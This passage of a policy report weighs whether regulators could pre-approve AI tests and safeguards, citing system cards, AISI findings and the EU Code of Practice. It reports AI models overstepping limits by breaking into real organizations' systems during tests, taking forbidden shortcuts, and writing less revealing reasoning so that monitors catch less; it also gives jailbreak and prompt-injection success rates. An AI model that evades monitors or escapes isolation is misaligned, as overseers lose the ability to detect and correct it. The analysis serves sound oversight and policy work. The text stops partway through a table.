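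There is also a limit to how much a procedure can change without a new review. METR's November update added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. These tasks make the suite more realistic, but they replace an automatic score with a human opinion. That would be a new method and need a new review, in which the regulator would want to know how often two METR researchers agree, just as the European Medicines Agency wanted to know how often pathologists do.

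On balance the reply is right, and approving procedures is the only version of the idea that can keep pace with the field. It offers less certainty than its advocates might hope, because the NRC's guide to accident-analysis methods is also a procedure for building and checking methods, and the NRC still reviews each method that a company builds with it. Before approving a procedure, a regulator should at least require the sponsor to submit a complete set of tasks made with it and results from several models.

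### Training toward an approved test

Once a test has official approval, developers have more reason to prepare their models for it. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original data were between one and four hours long, the range that frontier models had reached in 2025. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer that trained its model on similar problems could raise the model's measured time horizon considerably, even without intending to.

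METR found a possible sign of this in Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40 percent when METR excluded the public tasks. Most of the drop came from the five machine-learning tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, all of which are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that kind of work. There are too few tasks to tell, which is a reason to report the result on private tasks every time.

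A long time horizon is good publicity, but if a regulator treated it as a sign of danger, developers would have a reason to train for a shorter one. Training that shortened the measured time horizon on the approved tasks alone, and left the model just as capable at similar tasks, would be far more dangerous than training that lengthened it, which would make the regulator too cautious.

Keeping the tasks secret helps against both. A regulator could publish the method but keep the tasks confidential, as the NRC does with trade secrets. NIST has begun a program that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a tester has to send each task to the model, which often runs on the developer's servers. For open-source models, METR uses only hosting companies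 that agree to retain no data. An approval should require the same of developers.

Another defense is to keep adding new tasks. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions for a benchmark of 544 prompts, which measures whether models answer simple questions consistently. Google asks for questions that today's models still get wrong. That keeps the benchmark hard, but adding questions could lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. A regulator would need new questions to be as difficult as the old ones, or a way to correct for the difference.

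### Which methods are ready now

Statistical methods are the best candidates for pre-approval. NIST's AI 800-3 describes a way to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrates it with 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. In many cases it was more precise than current techniques. Unlike a benchmark, such a method doesn't become too easy as models improve. Many developers could cite it, and a reviewer can check it without knowing which models it will be used on. Rules for repeating runs, recording them and reviewing suspected cheating have most of the same advantages, though the cheating rules will need revision as models find new ways to cheat.

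The regulator could next approve tests with short, checkable answers, if they support a narrow claim and their questions stay secret. It should estimate when models will reach each test's ceiling and have the approval expire well before then. Frontier models made significant progress on Google's benchmark in six months, so approvals of a year or more would be hard to justify.

METR's time horizon isn't ready for approval as a measurement of individual frontier models because its confidence intervals are too wide and, as the result for Sol shows, one scoring rule can change the estimate more than twentyfold. A regulator could approve the procedure once METR had fixed its criteria for choosing tasks. Until then, the regulator could use the trend in horizons to predict when other tests will stop being useful.

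The last tests the regulator should pre-approve are those of a model's behavior, such as whether it deceives its users. A model that recognizes such a test can pass it by behaving well only while the test lasts, and no procedure set in advance can yet rule that out. The regulator can still use these tests in its full review of a particular model, when staff can read the transcripts and ask for another test if something looks wrong.

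## Pre-approving safeguards for AI models

Unlike a fuel code, a safeguard has opponents who try to defeat it. They may be people who want a model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack, people who want to steal the model, or the model itself, when it takes actions that its developer has ruled out. An approval is more likely to hold for the next model if the safeguard only has to stop people, because a new release changes the model far more than it changes them.

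### What could defeat each safeguard

Access checks, weight security and misuse filters mainly guard against people. Access checks confirm users' identities before they get dangerous capabilities. Weight security protects the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its other safeguards. Misuse filters scan requests and answers and block harmful ones. A filter that detects instructions for growing a dangerous virus should detect them whichever model wrote them.

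Monitoring and isolation also have to work when the model itself tries to get around them. A monitor checks what an AI agent does, and often the reasoning it writes out first, for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. Isolation cuts a model off from the internet and other systems during tests. A more capable model may get past either safeguard where its predecessor failed. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a monitor's guarantee depends on the assumption that a misbehaving model leaves evidence, whereas a text filter's guarantee requires few assumptions about the model.

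| Safeguard | What could defeat it | What an approval could cover for later models |
|---|---|---|
| Access checks | False or stolen identities | The checks |
| Weight security | Thieves and insiders | The controls, up to a stated level of capability |
| Filter that reads text | Users who disguise requests | The filter, for stated subjects and products |
| Filter that reads the model's internal activity | Disguised requests, or a change of model | The procedure for retraining and testing it |
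| Refusal training | Disguised requests, or a change of model | The tests of refusals |
| Monitoring | A model that hides what it is doing | The monitor, if a new model evades it no more often |
| Isolation during tests | A model that finds a way out, or a faulty setup | The setup, with a check before each use |

### What developers already reuse

Developers reuse one model's safeguards for another without any regulator's approval. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October with the chemical and biological safeguards it had used for Claude Opus 5, released in July. It treats all three models as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It gave Claude Opus 5.5, which is much better at the research needed for new weapons, broader safeguards that also restrict some biology research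 with both good and harmful uses.

OpenAI similarly reused safeguards from earlier models. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna use the safeguards built for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. For Astra, its most capable model, OpenAI started from GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards but changed several of them.

| New model | Carried over | Tested again or added |
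|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5's chemical and biological safeguards | Dangerous capabilities, and ability to evade a monitor |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | The GPT-5.6 safeguards | Refusals and resistance to known attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | The layered design of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards | Retrained internal filters, stronger refusals, new searches for attacks, and monitoring of customers' agents |

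Anthropic also did less testing of Haiku 5.5's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, because the model was not at the frontier. It used only automated tests, without the studies of human experts and participants that it sometimes adds.

Between September 3 and early October, each company released three models, two of which could use older safeguards. If a regulator had approved those safeguards, the approval would not have covered a third of the uses. Assuming the earlier illustrative figures and 200 hours to check each citation, the time saved by the third release would have at least matched the time spent on the approval.

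That is encouraging, but the exceptions were Opus 5.5 and Astra, the models a regulator would most want to examine. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026. Approving one fixed set of safeguards would therefore have saved work mainly on the cheaper models.

Some safeguards are easy to separate from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. A regulator could review those safeguards separately from the model, much as the NRC reviews a component separately from a plant.

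### Cases that don't fit the sorting

Some filters that guard against misuse by people can't be reused unchanged on a new model. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used filters that detect patterns in the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another check assesses whether it is harmful. Because these patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes the filters separately for each one. A regulator could approve the training procedure, but the filters' error rate would still need to be measured on each new model.

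A text filter has the opposite problem, because it can work as well as before while more harmful answers get through. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier models' refusals. Astra refused 97.3 percent of the prompts on high-risk biology, and Luna refused 73.8 percent. Of 1,000 such prompts, 27 would get past Astra and 262 past Luna. If the same filter stood behind both models and missed 5 percent of what reached it, about one harmful answer would get through with Astra and 13 with Luna. Ordinary users seldom send prompts like these, so the rates are a poor guide to normal use, but they show that a less capable model can depend more on its filter.

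"Less capable" also needs a definition. Haiku 5.5 is generally weaker than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic found that it did better than both on the part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic reasonably kept the older safeguards. An approval that covered "models weaker than Opus 5" would have to specify which abilities to compare.

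Access checks carry over well from one model to the next, but admitting the wrong person can do more harm when the new model is more capable. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a less restricted service called Daybreak Blue. Astra completes 92 percent of test requests to write code proving that a security flaw is exploitable when used through this service, compared with 2.4 percent otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures are similar, at 90 and 5 percent, but Astra can find and exploit flaws in better-protected systems. Someone who got in with a stolen identity would therefore gain more from Astra than from Sol, even if the identity check worked equally well for both. The approval should state how often the check admits the wrong person, and reviewers should decide whether that rate is acceptable during each model's full review.

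An approval that named only the model, and not the product, would overstate the protection, because safeguards can differ between products that use the same model. OpenAI's new monitoring of customers' agents doesn't cover Astra in one of the company's programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In another interface, the monitoring system can send alerts about some requests but can't pause the conversation.

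### Guidance on testing misuse safeguards

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the closest thing to an NRC guide on this subject. Its five principles form a step-by-step plan for assessing safeguards, and a template turns them into questions for developers. AISI drew on its own tests of several companies' safeguards and hopes to standardize how developers evaluate safeguards and present the results to outsiders.

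AISI has also written an example safety case, introduced in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. It could help a sponsor the way the NRC staff's framework for fuel-rod cooling models does, though AISI has had only a few years and a small number of AI models to learn from.

Even with a common template, the regulator would have to decide how much testing is enough, and it would probably want a number.

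### Zero successes in 299 attempts

Suppose the regulator approves a misuse filter on the condition that each later applicant has testers attack it 299 times without success. The number comes from the formula used for fuel temperatures. If an attack really succeeded 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no successes in 299 independent attempts would be

0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

Since that is just under 5 percent, 299 failures support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is below 1 percent.

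A rate below 1 percent may not be good enough. At exactly 1 percent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, like the random inputs to a fuel code, but people who attack filters notice which requests fail and change the next one.

A filter could block everyone's first 20 attempts but let a careful attacker learn enough from them to succeed 10 percent of the time afterwards. If 299 testers try once each, they all fail and the filter meets the condition. If the careful attacker makes 50 attempts, each of the last 30 has a 10 percent chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent.

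Attempts are also not independent if a tester writes 299 small variations on one idea. If the filter happens to recognize that idea, the result is closer to one failed attempt than to 299.

It would be better to count campaigns. In each campaign, a tester or an automated attacker would start fresh with a fixed limit of, say, 200 attempts, and could learn from every failure. The formula would then apply to campaigns, if the testers worked separately and used different approaches. No successes in 59 campaigns would support the claim that fewer than 5 percent of such campaigns succeed. Lowering that to 1 percent would take 299 campaigns. If each campaign took 40 hours of skilled work, 59 would take 2,360 hours and 299 almost 12,000, so most regulators would probably have to accept the weaker claim or rely partly on automated attackers.

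OpenAI already reports one of its tests in roughly this form. The attackers in that test adapt over several turns, and the model passes at a given budget only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor to search automatically for attacks that work on many kinds of request.

Published results for a related threat show how much the measured success rate depends on the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of an agent that reads it. The security company Gray Swan estimated that in 8.5 percent of cases, at least one of 15 such attempts against Astra succeeded. If all the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the success rate per attempt would be about 0.6 percent. A developer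 could truthfully report either figure, though the second is about 14 times lower.

The condition should also set a separate limit for each kind of use, because an average can hide a weakness in one of them. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reported an overall 7.1 percent chance of success within 15 attempts against Haiku 5.5, but the figure was 0.2 percent for coding and 24.4 percent for operating a computer through its screen.

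Testers also have to look for new attacks on each model. When OpenAI retested Astra with attacks it already knew, it found no material decline in resistance. It also searched for new techniques, found some that worked, and then added defenses against them. A regulator that accepted only the retest would have missed those techniques. After each repair, the count of failed attacks should restart at zero, because failures against the old version don't prove anything about the new one.

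### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Anyone who approved a reasoning monitor for Sol and let the approval carry over to Astra would have relied on a weaker safeguard than the one they reviewed.

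OpenAI tested this by having a second model, the monitor, read the record of a task and answer a question about what Astra had done, then comparing the answers with what had happened. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Astra was harder to judge from its reasoning at most reasoning lengths, mainly because it often wrote little or nothing that would help the monitor. When it reasoned at greater length, much of the difference disappeared, though some remained in two of the test settings.

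A separate test measured how well models can control their reasoning by asking them to write it in a particular way. For reasoning of about the same length, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 16.1 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 percent of the time. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out evidence of misbehavior.

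Astra was easier than Sol to judge from its actions alone, partly because it was less skilled at hiding leaks. In one setting, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often for this reason. The result might suggest that a monitor of actions could carry over to later models, but a later model might hide leaks more skillfully.

How much sabotage is caught depends heavily on the kind of monitor. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage an isolated copy of OpenAI's systems, a highly sensitive monitor that could see Astra's reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority level, which alerts the security team. The test was easier for the sensitive monitor because OpenAI had set it up for that test and cared little about false alarms. An approval should state the false-alarm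 rate along with the detection rate, since staff who receive too many alarms may stop reading them.

OpenAI's main defense is that Astra misbehaves less. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But OpenAI identified these cases by judging the models' reasoning, so some of the decline could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Other tests are more convincing because they measured actions. On very hard cybersecurity problems with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra is probably better behaved in those settings, but a regulator wouldn't approve a safeguard for a new model on the grounds that the model is less likely to misbehave.

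Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were also alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industrywide standard on monitoring reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but is still looking for the cause.

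Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion as OpenAI's. The company checks whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor catching it. Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. On one test with the reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent of the time, partly because Haiku 5.5 often declined to try.

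These results suggest that a developer could reasonably cite an approved monitor for a new model if the model evaded it no more often than the approved reference model on a fixed set of tests, both with its reasoning visible and with it hidden. Weaker models from the same developer would often pass, and the reviewer would have only a few numbers to check. Astra would have failed with Sol as the reference model. OpenAI has said that it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it didn't specify the limit, which a regulator would need to put in writing.

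### Isolation and the tests that reached real companies

Isolation gets harder as models improve. The isolation used for earlier models was no longer enough once OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and many training runs and tests stayed paused until they met the new standard.

AISI's most recent findings on Astra, which OpenAI published with the model, show that an instruction is a poor substitute for isolation. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tests in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, though Astra could not reach any real systems. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the test, such as attacking the suppliers of open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500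 runs.

That is a big improvement. But if the true rate is 0.4 percent, a batch of 299 runs has about a 30 percent chance of showing no attacks, and a developer that made 100,000 such runs would expect about 400 attacks. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of the company's models. In six of the runs, a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, and three organizations were affected in all. All six runs took place in or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

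Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several things people had counted as separate, as with Ariane 5's two guidance units. Anthropic's six runs used three models and three invented scenarios, but the same mistake about internet access affected all six.

The models' own restraint wasn't a reliable second barrier. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it realized its target was real, but it had already broken in.

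An approved test environment could spread such a fault much further. Irregular also tests OpenAI's models, and reported evaluating Astra without access to the public internet. If a regulator approved one contractor's environment and most developers adopted it, a single wrong setting could expose several companies' models at once. The argument for standard environments is still strong, because a specialist that isolates models every day should make fewer mistakes than a developer that builds its own setup for each test. Some escapes also have no shared cause. In July, OpenAI models reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after breaking out through a previously unknown software flaw.

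A common cause can also make safeguards within one company fail together. If refusals and a filter each stop 90 percent of harmful requests, 1 percent get through when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 percent get through when both miss the same requests. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its filters to make shared mistakes less likely. That should help, but both still follow the company's view of which requests are dangerous, so a danger the company hasn't thought of could get past both.

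A risk assessment that relies on an earlier one can repeat its mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose a very low risk of acting in unintended ways. Anthropic published that assessment on July 24, the day it identified the three incidents. In August it raised its estimate of this kind of risk from very low to low.

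An approval for a test environment should therefore require two barriers controlled by different organizations, such as the contractor's isolation and a separate block on the developer's side. Before each test, someone should also try to reach the internet from inside the environment. Anthropic acknowledged that such careful checks and live monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner. The earliest incidents happened in April, but the company found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

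The approval also needs a rule about who must be told of a fault and how soon. Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it first saw signs of trouble, but it didn't notify Irregular until July 27. If many developers shared a test environment, a delay like that could leave the others testing for four days with the same connection open.

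## Reviewing only what is new in an AI model

A company applying to build a second reactor of the same design can list what it has changed, such as a larger pump or a different fuel. An AI developer can't list changed parts this way, because even a short round of extra training can slightly change nearly all of the numbers, or weights, that make up a model. A reviewer who compared the weights of two models would learn almost nothing about which was more dangerous.

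A model can also become riskier while its weights stay the same. The developer might give it more computing time for each answer, connect it to a web browser, or start selling it to people who couldn't get it before.

### What counts as new

A review that relies on earlier approvals needs to define "new" relative to each approval. A model is new for a given approval if it differs from the last fully reviewed model (the reference model) in a way that could make one of that approval's assumptions false. The same model might therefore be new for the approval of a monitor that reads its reasoning but not for the approval of a filter that reads its answers.

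Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would be a simpler measure, but it can miss capable models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in the same month as the veto. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Models of this kind also do better with more computing time for each answer, which training compute doesn't measure.

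Training compute is also hard to define. A developer might use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the extra computation should count, and two regulators could reasonably answer differently about the same model.

One proposal is for the law to cover large developers instead of particular models. That is a good way to decide which companies need oversight, but a reviewer would still have to decide what to examine in each new model. To help with this, the developer could declare what is different about the model under five headings.

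| Heading | What the developer declares | How to confirm that an approval still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on a fixed list of tests, beside the reference model's scores | Rerun the tests on both models with the most thinking time customers can buy |
| Behavior | Changes in how often the model refuses, cheats, hides its reasoning or recognizes tests | Repeat the same scenarios with both models and read a sample of the records |
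| Safeguards | Every filter, monitor or access check that the developer has added, retrained or removed | Run new attack campaigns against each changed safeguard |
| Tools | New tools, longer unattended work and contact with other agents | Repeat the dangerous-capability tests with the tools switched on |
| Use | New products, customers and languages, and any permission to retrain the model | Follow requests through each product to see which safeguards they meet |

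A developer can declare only the differences it has noticed, so reviewers should choose some tests themselves and ask about changes in architecture and training methods. Such a change is a reason to test the model's behavior more thoroughly, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

### The EU's rule for models no riskier than the last

The European Union already lets developers do less for a model that is no riskier than one they have assessed. The rule is part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Providers that sign the code assess each model for four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks,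 harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They send the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.

A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for one of these risks if it meets three conditions:

- After identifying the model's risks, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model.
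- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

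The reference model must either have passed the code's full assessment and been reported to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the model loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. By then, the developer may have replaced the newer model too.

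A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, called the rule "pretty broad ranging". The speaker gave the example of a developer such as Anthropic that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. The rule seldom helps with a developer's most capable model, because that model usually scores higher than its predecessor.

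If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations of that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to study it. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer need not publish summaries of its safety documents. The developer must still identify the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable and explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies.

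The rule therefore mostly removes outside scrutiny. The developer decides for itself whether its model qualifies, and the AI Office doesn't have to agree first. The office might not even see the developer's explanation until after release, because a developer acting in good faith can submit a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report need not include the comparison with the reference model. A regulator that adopted this rule should keep a small outside check of whether the two models are similar and save time on the deeper tests. The NRC's experience with Project Ike, where two enrichment plants turned out to be less alike than expected, is a good reason to do that check first.

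### How similar is similar enough

The condition that a model score no higher on any benchmark is stricter than it looks. Suppose two models are equally capable and the developer compares them on 20 independent benchmarks. It allows enough margin on each that chance alone produces an apparent increase only 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one apparent increase is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

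About two-thirds of such models would fail the condition if the developer applied it literally. The code avoids this by letting the developer disregard minor gains, but the developer then has to judge which gains are minor. The developer could also leave out an inconvenient benchmark. A regulator should set the list of tests and the permitted margin before anyone tests the new model.

The margin also determines how much testing is necessary. If each model evades a monitor with probability p, and the approval permits the new model to do so more often by at most d, the number of runs needed for each model is roughly

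n = 6.2 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With the factor of 6.2, a model that is no worse than the reference has an 80 percent chance of passing at 95 percent confidence. If p is 2 percent and the margin d is 1 percentage point, each model needs about 2,400 runs. Widening d to 3 points reduces that to about 270. Thousands of automated runs may be affordable, but thousands of trials with human experts are not, so for some risks the regulator would have to accept a wide margin or do a full review.

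Small permitted gains can also add up. If each of ten successive models scored 2 percent higher than the one before, the tenth would score 22 percent higher than the original reference model. The EU code appears to guard against this by requiring the reference model to have had the full assessment, unless it predates the chapter. An AI regulator should likewise never let one shortened review serve as the basis for the next.

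### What makes a developer assess a model again

An approval also needs triggers for another look after release. Under the EU code, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer said would undermine its argument has come about.
- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time.
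- People are using the model differently, or the developer has built it into other systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Something has cast doubt on the tests, or much better tests have become available.

The first example depends on a useful requirement that the developer write down in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. Nobody had done this for Ariane 5's guidance software. The last example concerns new evidence about a test, a kind of evidence that the NRC's error-reporting rules for fuel codes did not clearly cover.

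A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish a full assessment before releasing the change, but it needn't repeat parts of the earlier assessment that still apply.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to reviewing only what is new. It applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. Examples include new frontier models, changes such as letting customers retrain a model, and minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI therefore has to check whether an existing report still covers the model, much as an NRC reviewer checks whether a plant meets a topical report's limitations.

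In May, OpenAI (2026) also published the Frontier Governance Framework, which relates the company's practices to the EU code and California law but leaves the Preparedness Framework as their foundation. By August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A regulator shouldn't make its approvals depend on triggers that a developer can rewrite on its own.

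Anthropic's policy of October 2024 once required a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model met this threshold if its effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had increased fourfold. It also met the threshold if six months' worth of improvements had accumulated in fine-tuning and in getting the best performance out of the model. The second test was a sensible backstop for gains that the first might miss.

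Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, relies on Risk Reports. These explain why the company continues to develop and deploy its models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a decision to proceed rests partly on how little a model adds to the existing risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside party reviews the report if the model is "highly capable" and the company considers the report significantly redacted. GovAI calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

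Even a trigger stated in words needs testing. In April, Anthropic had to clarify version 3's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research because readers had found the wording unclear. A regulator could look for such problems earlier by asking several reviewers to apply a draft trigger to the same past models and comparing their answers.

### Approving changes before the developer makes them

A company that sells AI software for reading medical scans normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

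The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results that a change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their effects on one another. For example, a company might plan to adapt software that detects fractures to a second brand of scanner. The plan could require the company to collect 1,000 images from that scanner and release the update only if the software still found at least 94 percent of the fractures. If the software found 92 percent, the company would have to keep the old version or ask the FDA for a new review.

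This works for changes that a developer can describe and test in advance. An AI regulator could approve a plan to retrain a misuse filter every month on newly discovered attacks, if each version passed a sealed set of tests and didn't block many more harmless requests. The developer could then keep up with attackers without waiting for a reviewer.

Approving changes in advance would not work for a new frontier model. The developer of fracture software knows what the next version will do, but the developer of a frontier model often discovers the model's abilities only by training it. The EU code requires a developer to outline how it expects to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions might differ and which new safeguards it intends to add, but the outline doesn't authorize any of those changes.

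### Who could grant a binding approval

So far, developers mostly judge for themselves whether earlier work still applies. A binding approval would need a public body with the legal power to grant it and a duty to respect it afterwards.

The AI Act offers one route through harmonized standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission accepts by publishing a reference to them. A developer that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Article 55 extends this presumption to the most advanced general-purpose models. The code of practice carries less weight. Samwald and colleagues write that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

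The presumption is more final than the NRC's approval of a topical report, and every developer could use it. But committees usually take years to agree on a standard, so this route suits procedures that change slowly, such as statistical methods, but not a particular set of test questions or one company's filter.

The AI Office might fill that gap by publishing findings on individual methods and promising not to reopen them without new evidence. The promise would bind its staff as a matter of policy, as the NRC's does, but it wouldn't bind the courts. It would also be worth less than an NRC approval, because the AI Office doesn't license models.

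California has chosen to approve AI auditors. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, provides for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must develop the application requirements and criteria by January 1, 2028.

According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant for designation as a verifier must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it would assess. A verifier may charge those companies market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result. The verifier must report each year on its standards and methods, and the agency must set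 up procedures for deciding whether to suspend or end a designation.

The state therefore looks at methods only as evidence of a verifier's competence. The law doesn't provide for a separate decision on whether a method is valid or which models it suits. If two designated verifiers used different tests and disagreed about a model, their designations wouldn't settle which test was right. A verifier could also start using a new method after designation and describe it only in its next annual report.

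The law doesn't require developers to hire a verifier and gives them little reason to. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive. Earlier drafts offered much more legal protection. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private organization had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A draft reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Dropping both provisions was prudent because nobody yet knows how well certification would predict safety.

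The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls California's law a "first-in-the-nation framework", but LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) shows that Virginia enacted a framework for such verifiers in April. One provision of California's law is close to the idea of a topical report. The agency must, where practicable, let companies reuse audits and reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. If the agency also published which methods it had examined and what limits it had found, designated verifiers could begin to build a shared record.

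### Citing approvals in a safety case

Developers would cite the approvals in the safety case for each new model, whoever grants them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows how to argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer identifies ways someone could cause harm, chooses tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and presents evidence that the model can't do those tasks. The same structure works for biological risks.

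Suppose a developer's Model A had a full review in January, and Model B is ready in June. Model B is much better than Model A at software and about the same at biology. It often writes down little of its reasoning. It will go into the same chat and coding products as Model A, and also into a new agent that operates a web browser by looking at the screen. The regulator has approved six items that the developer wants to cite.

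| Approved item | What is different about Model B | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical method for scoring tests | Nothing relevant | Holds |
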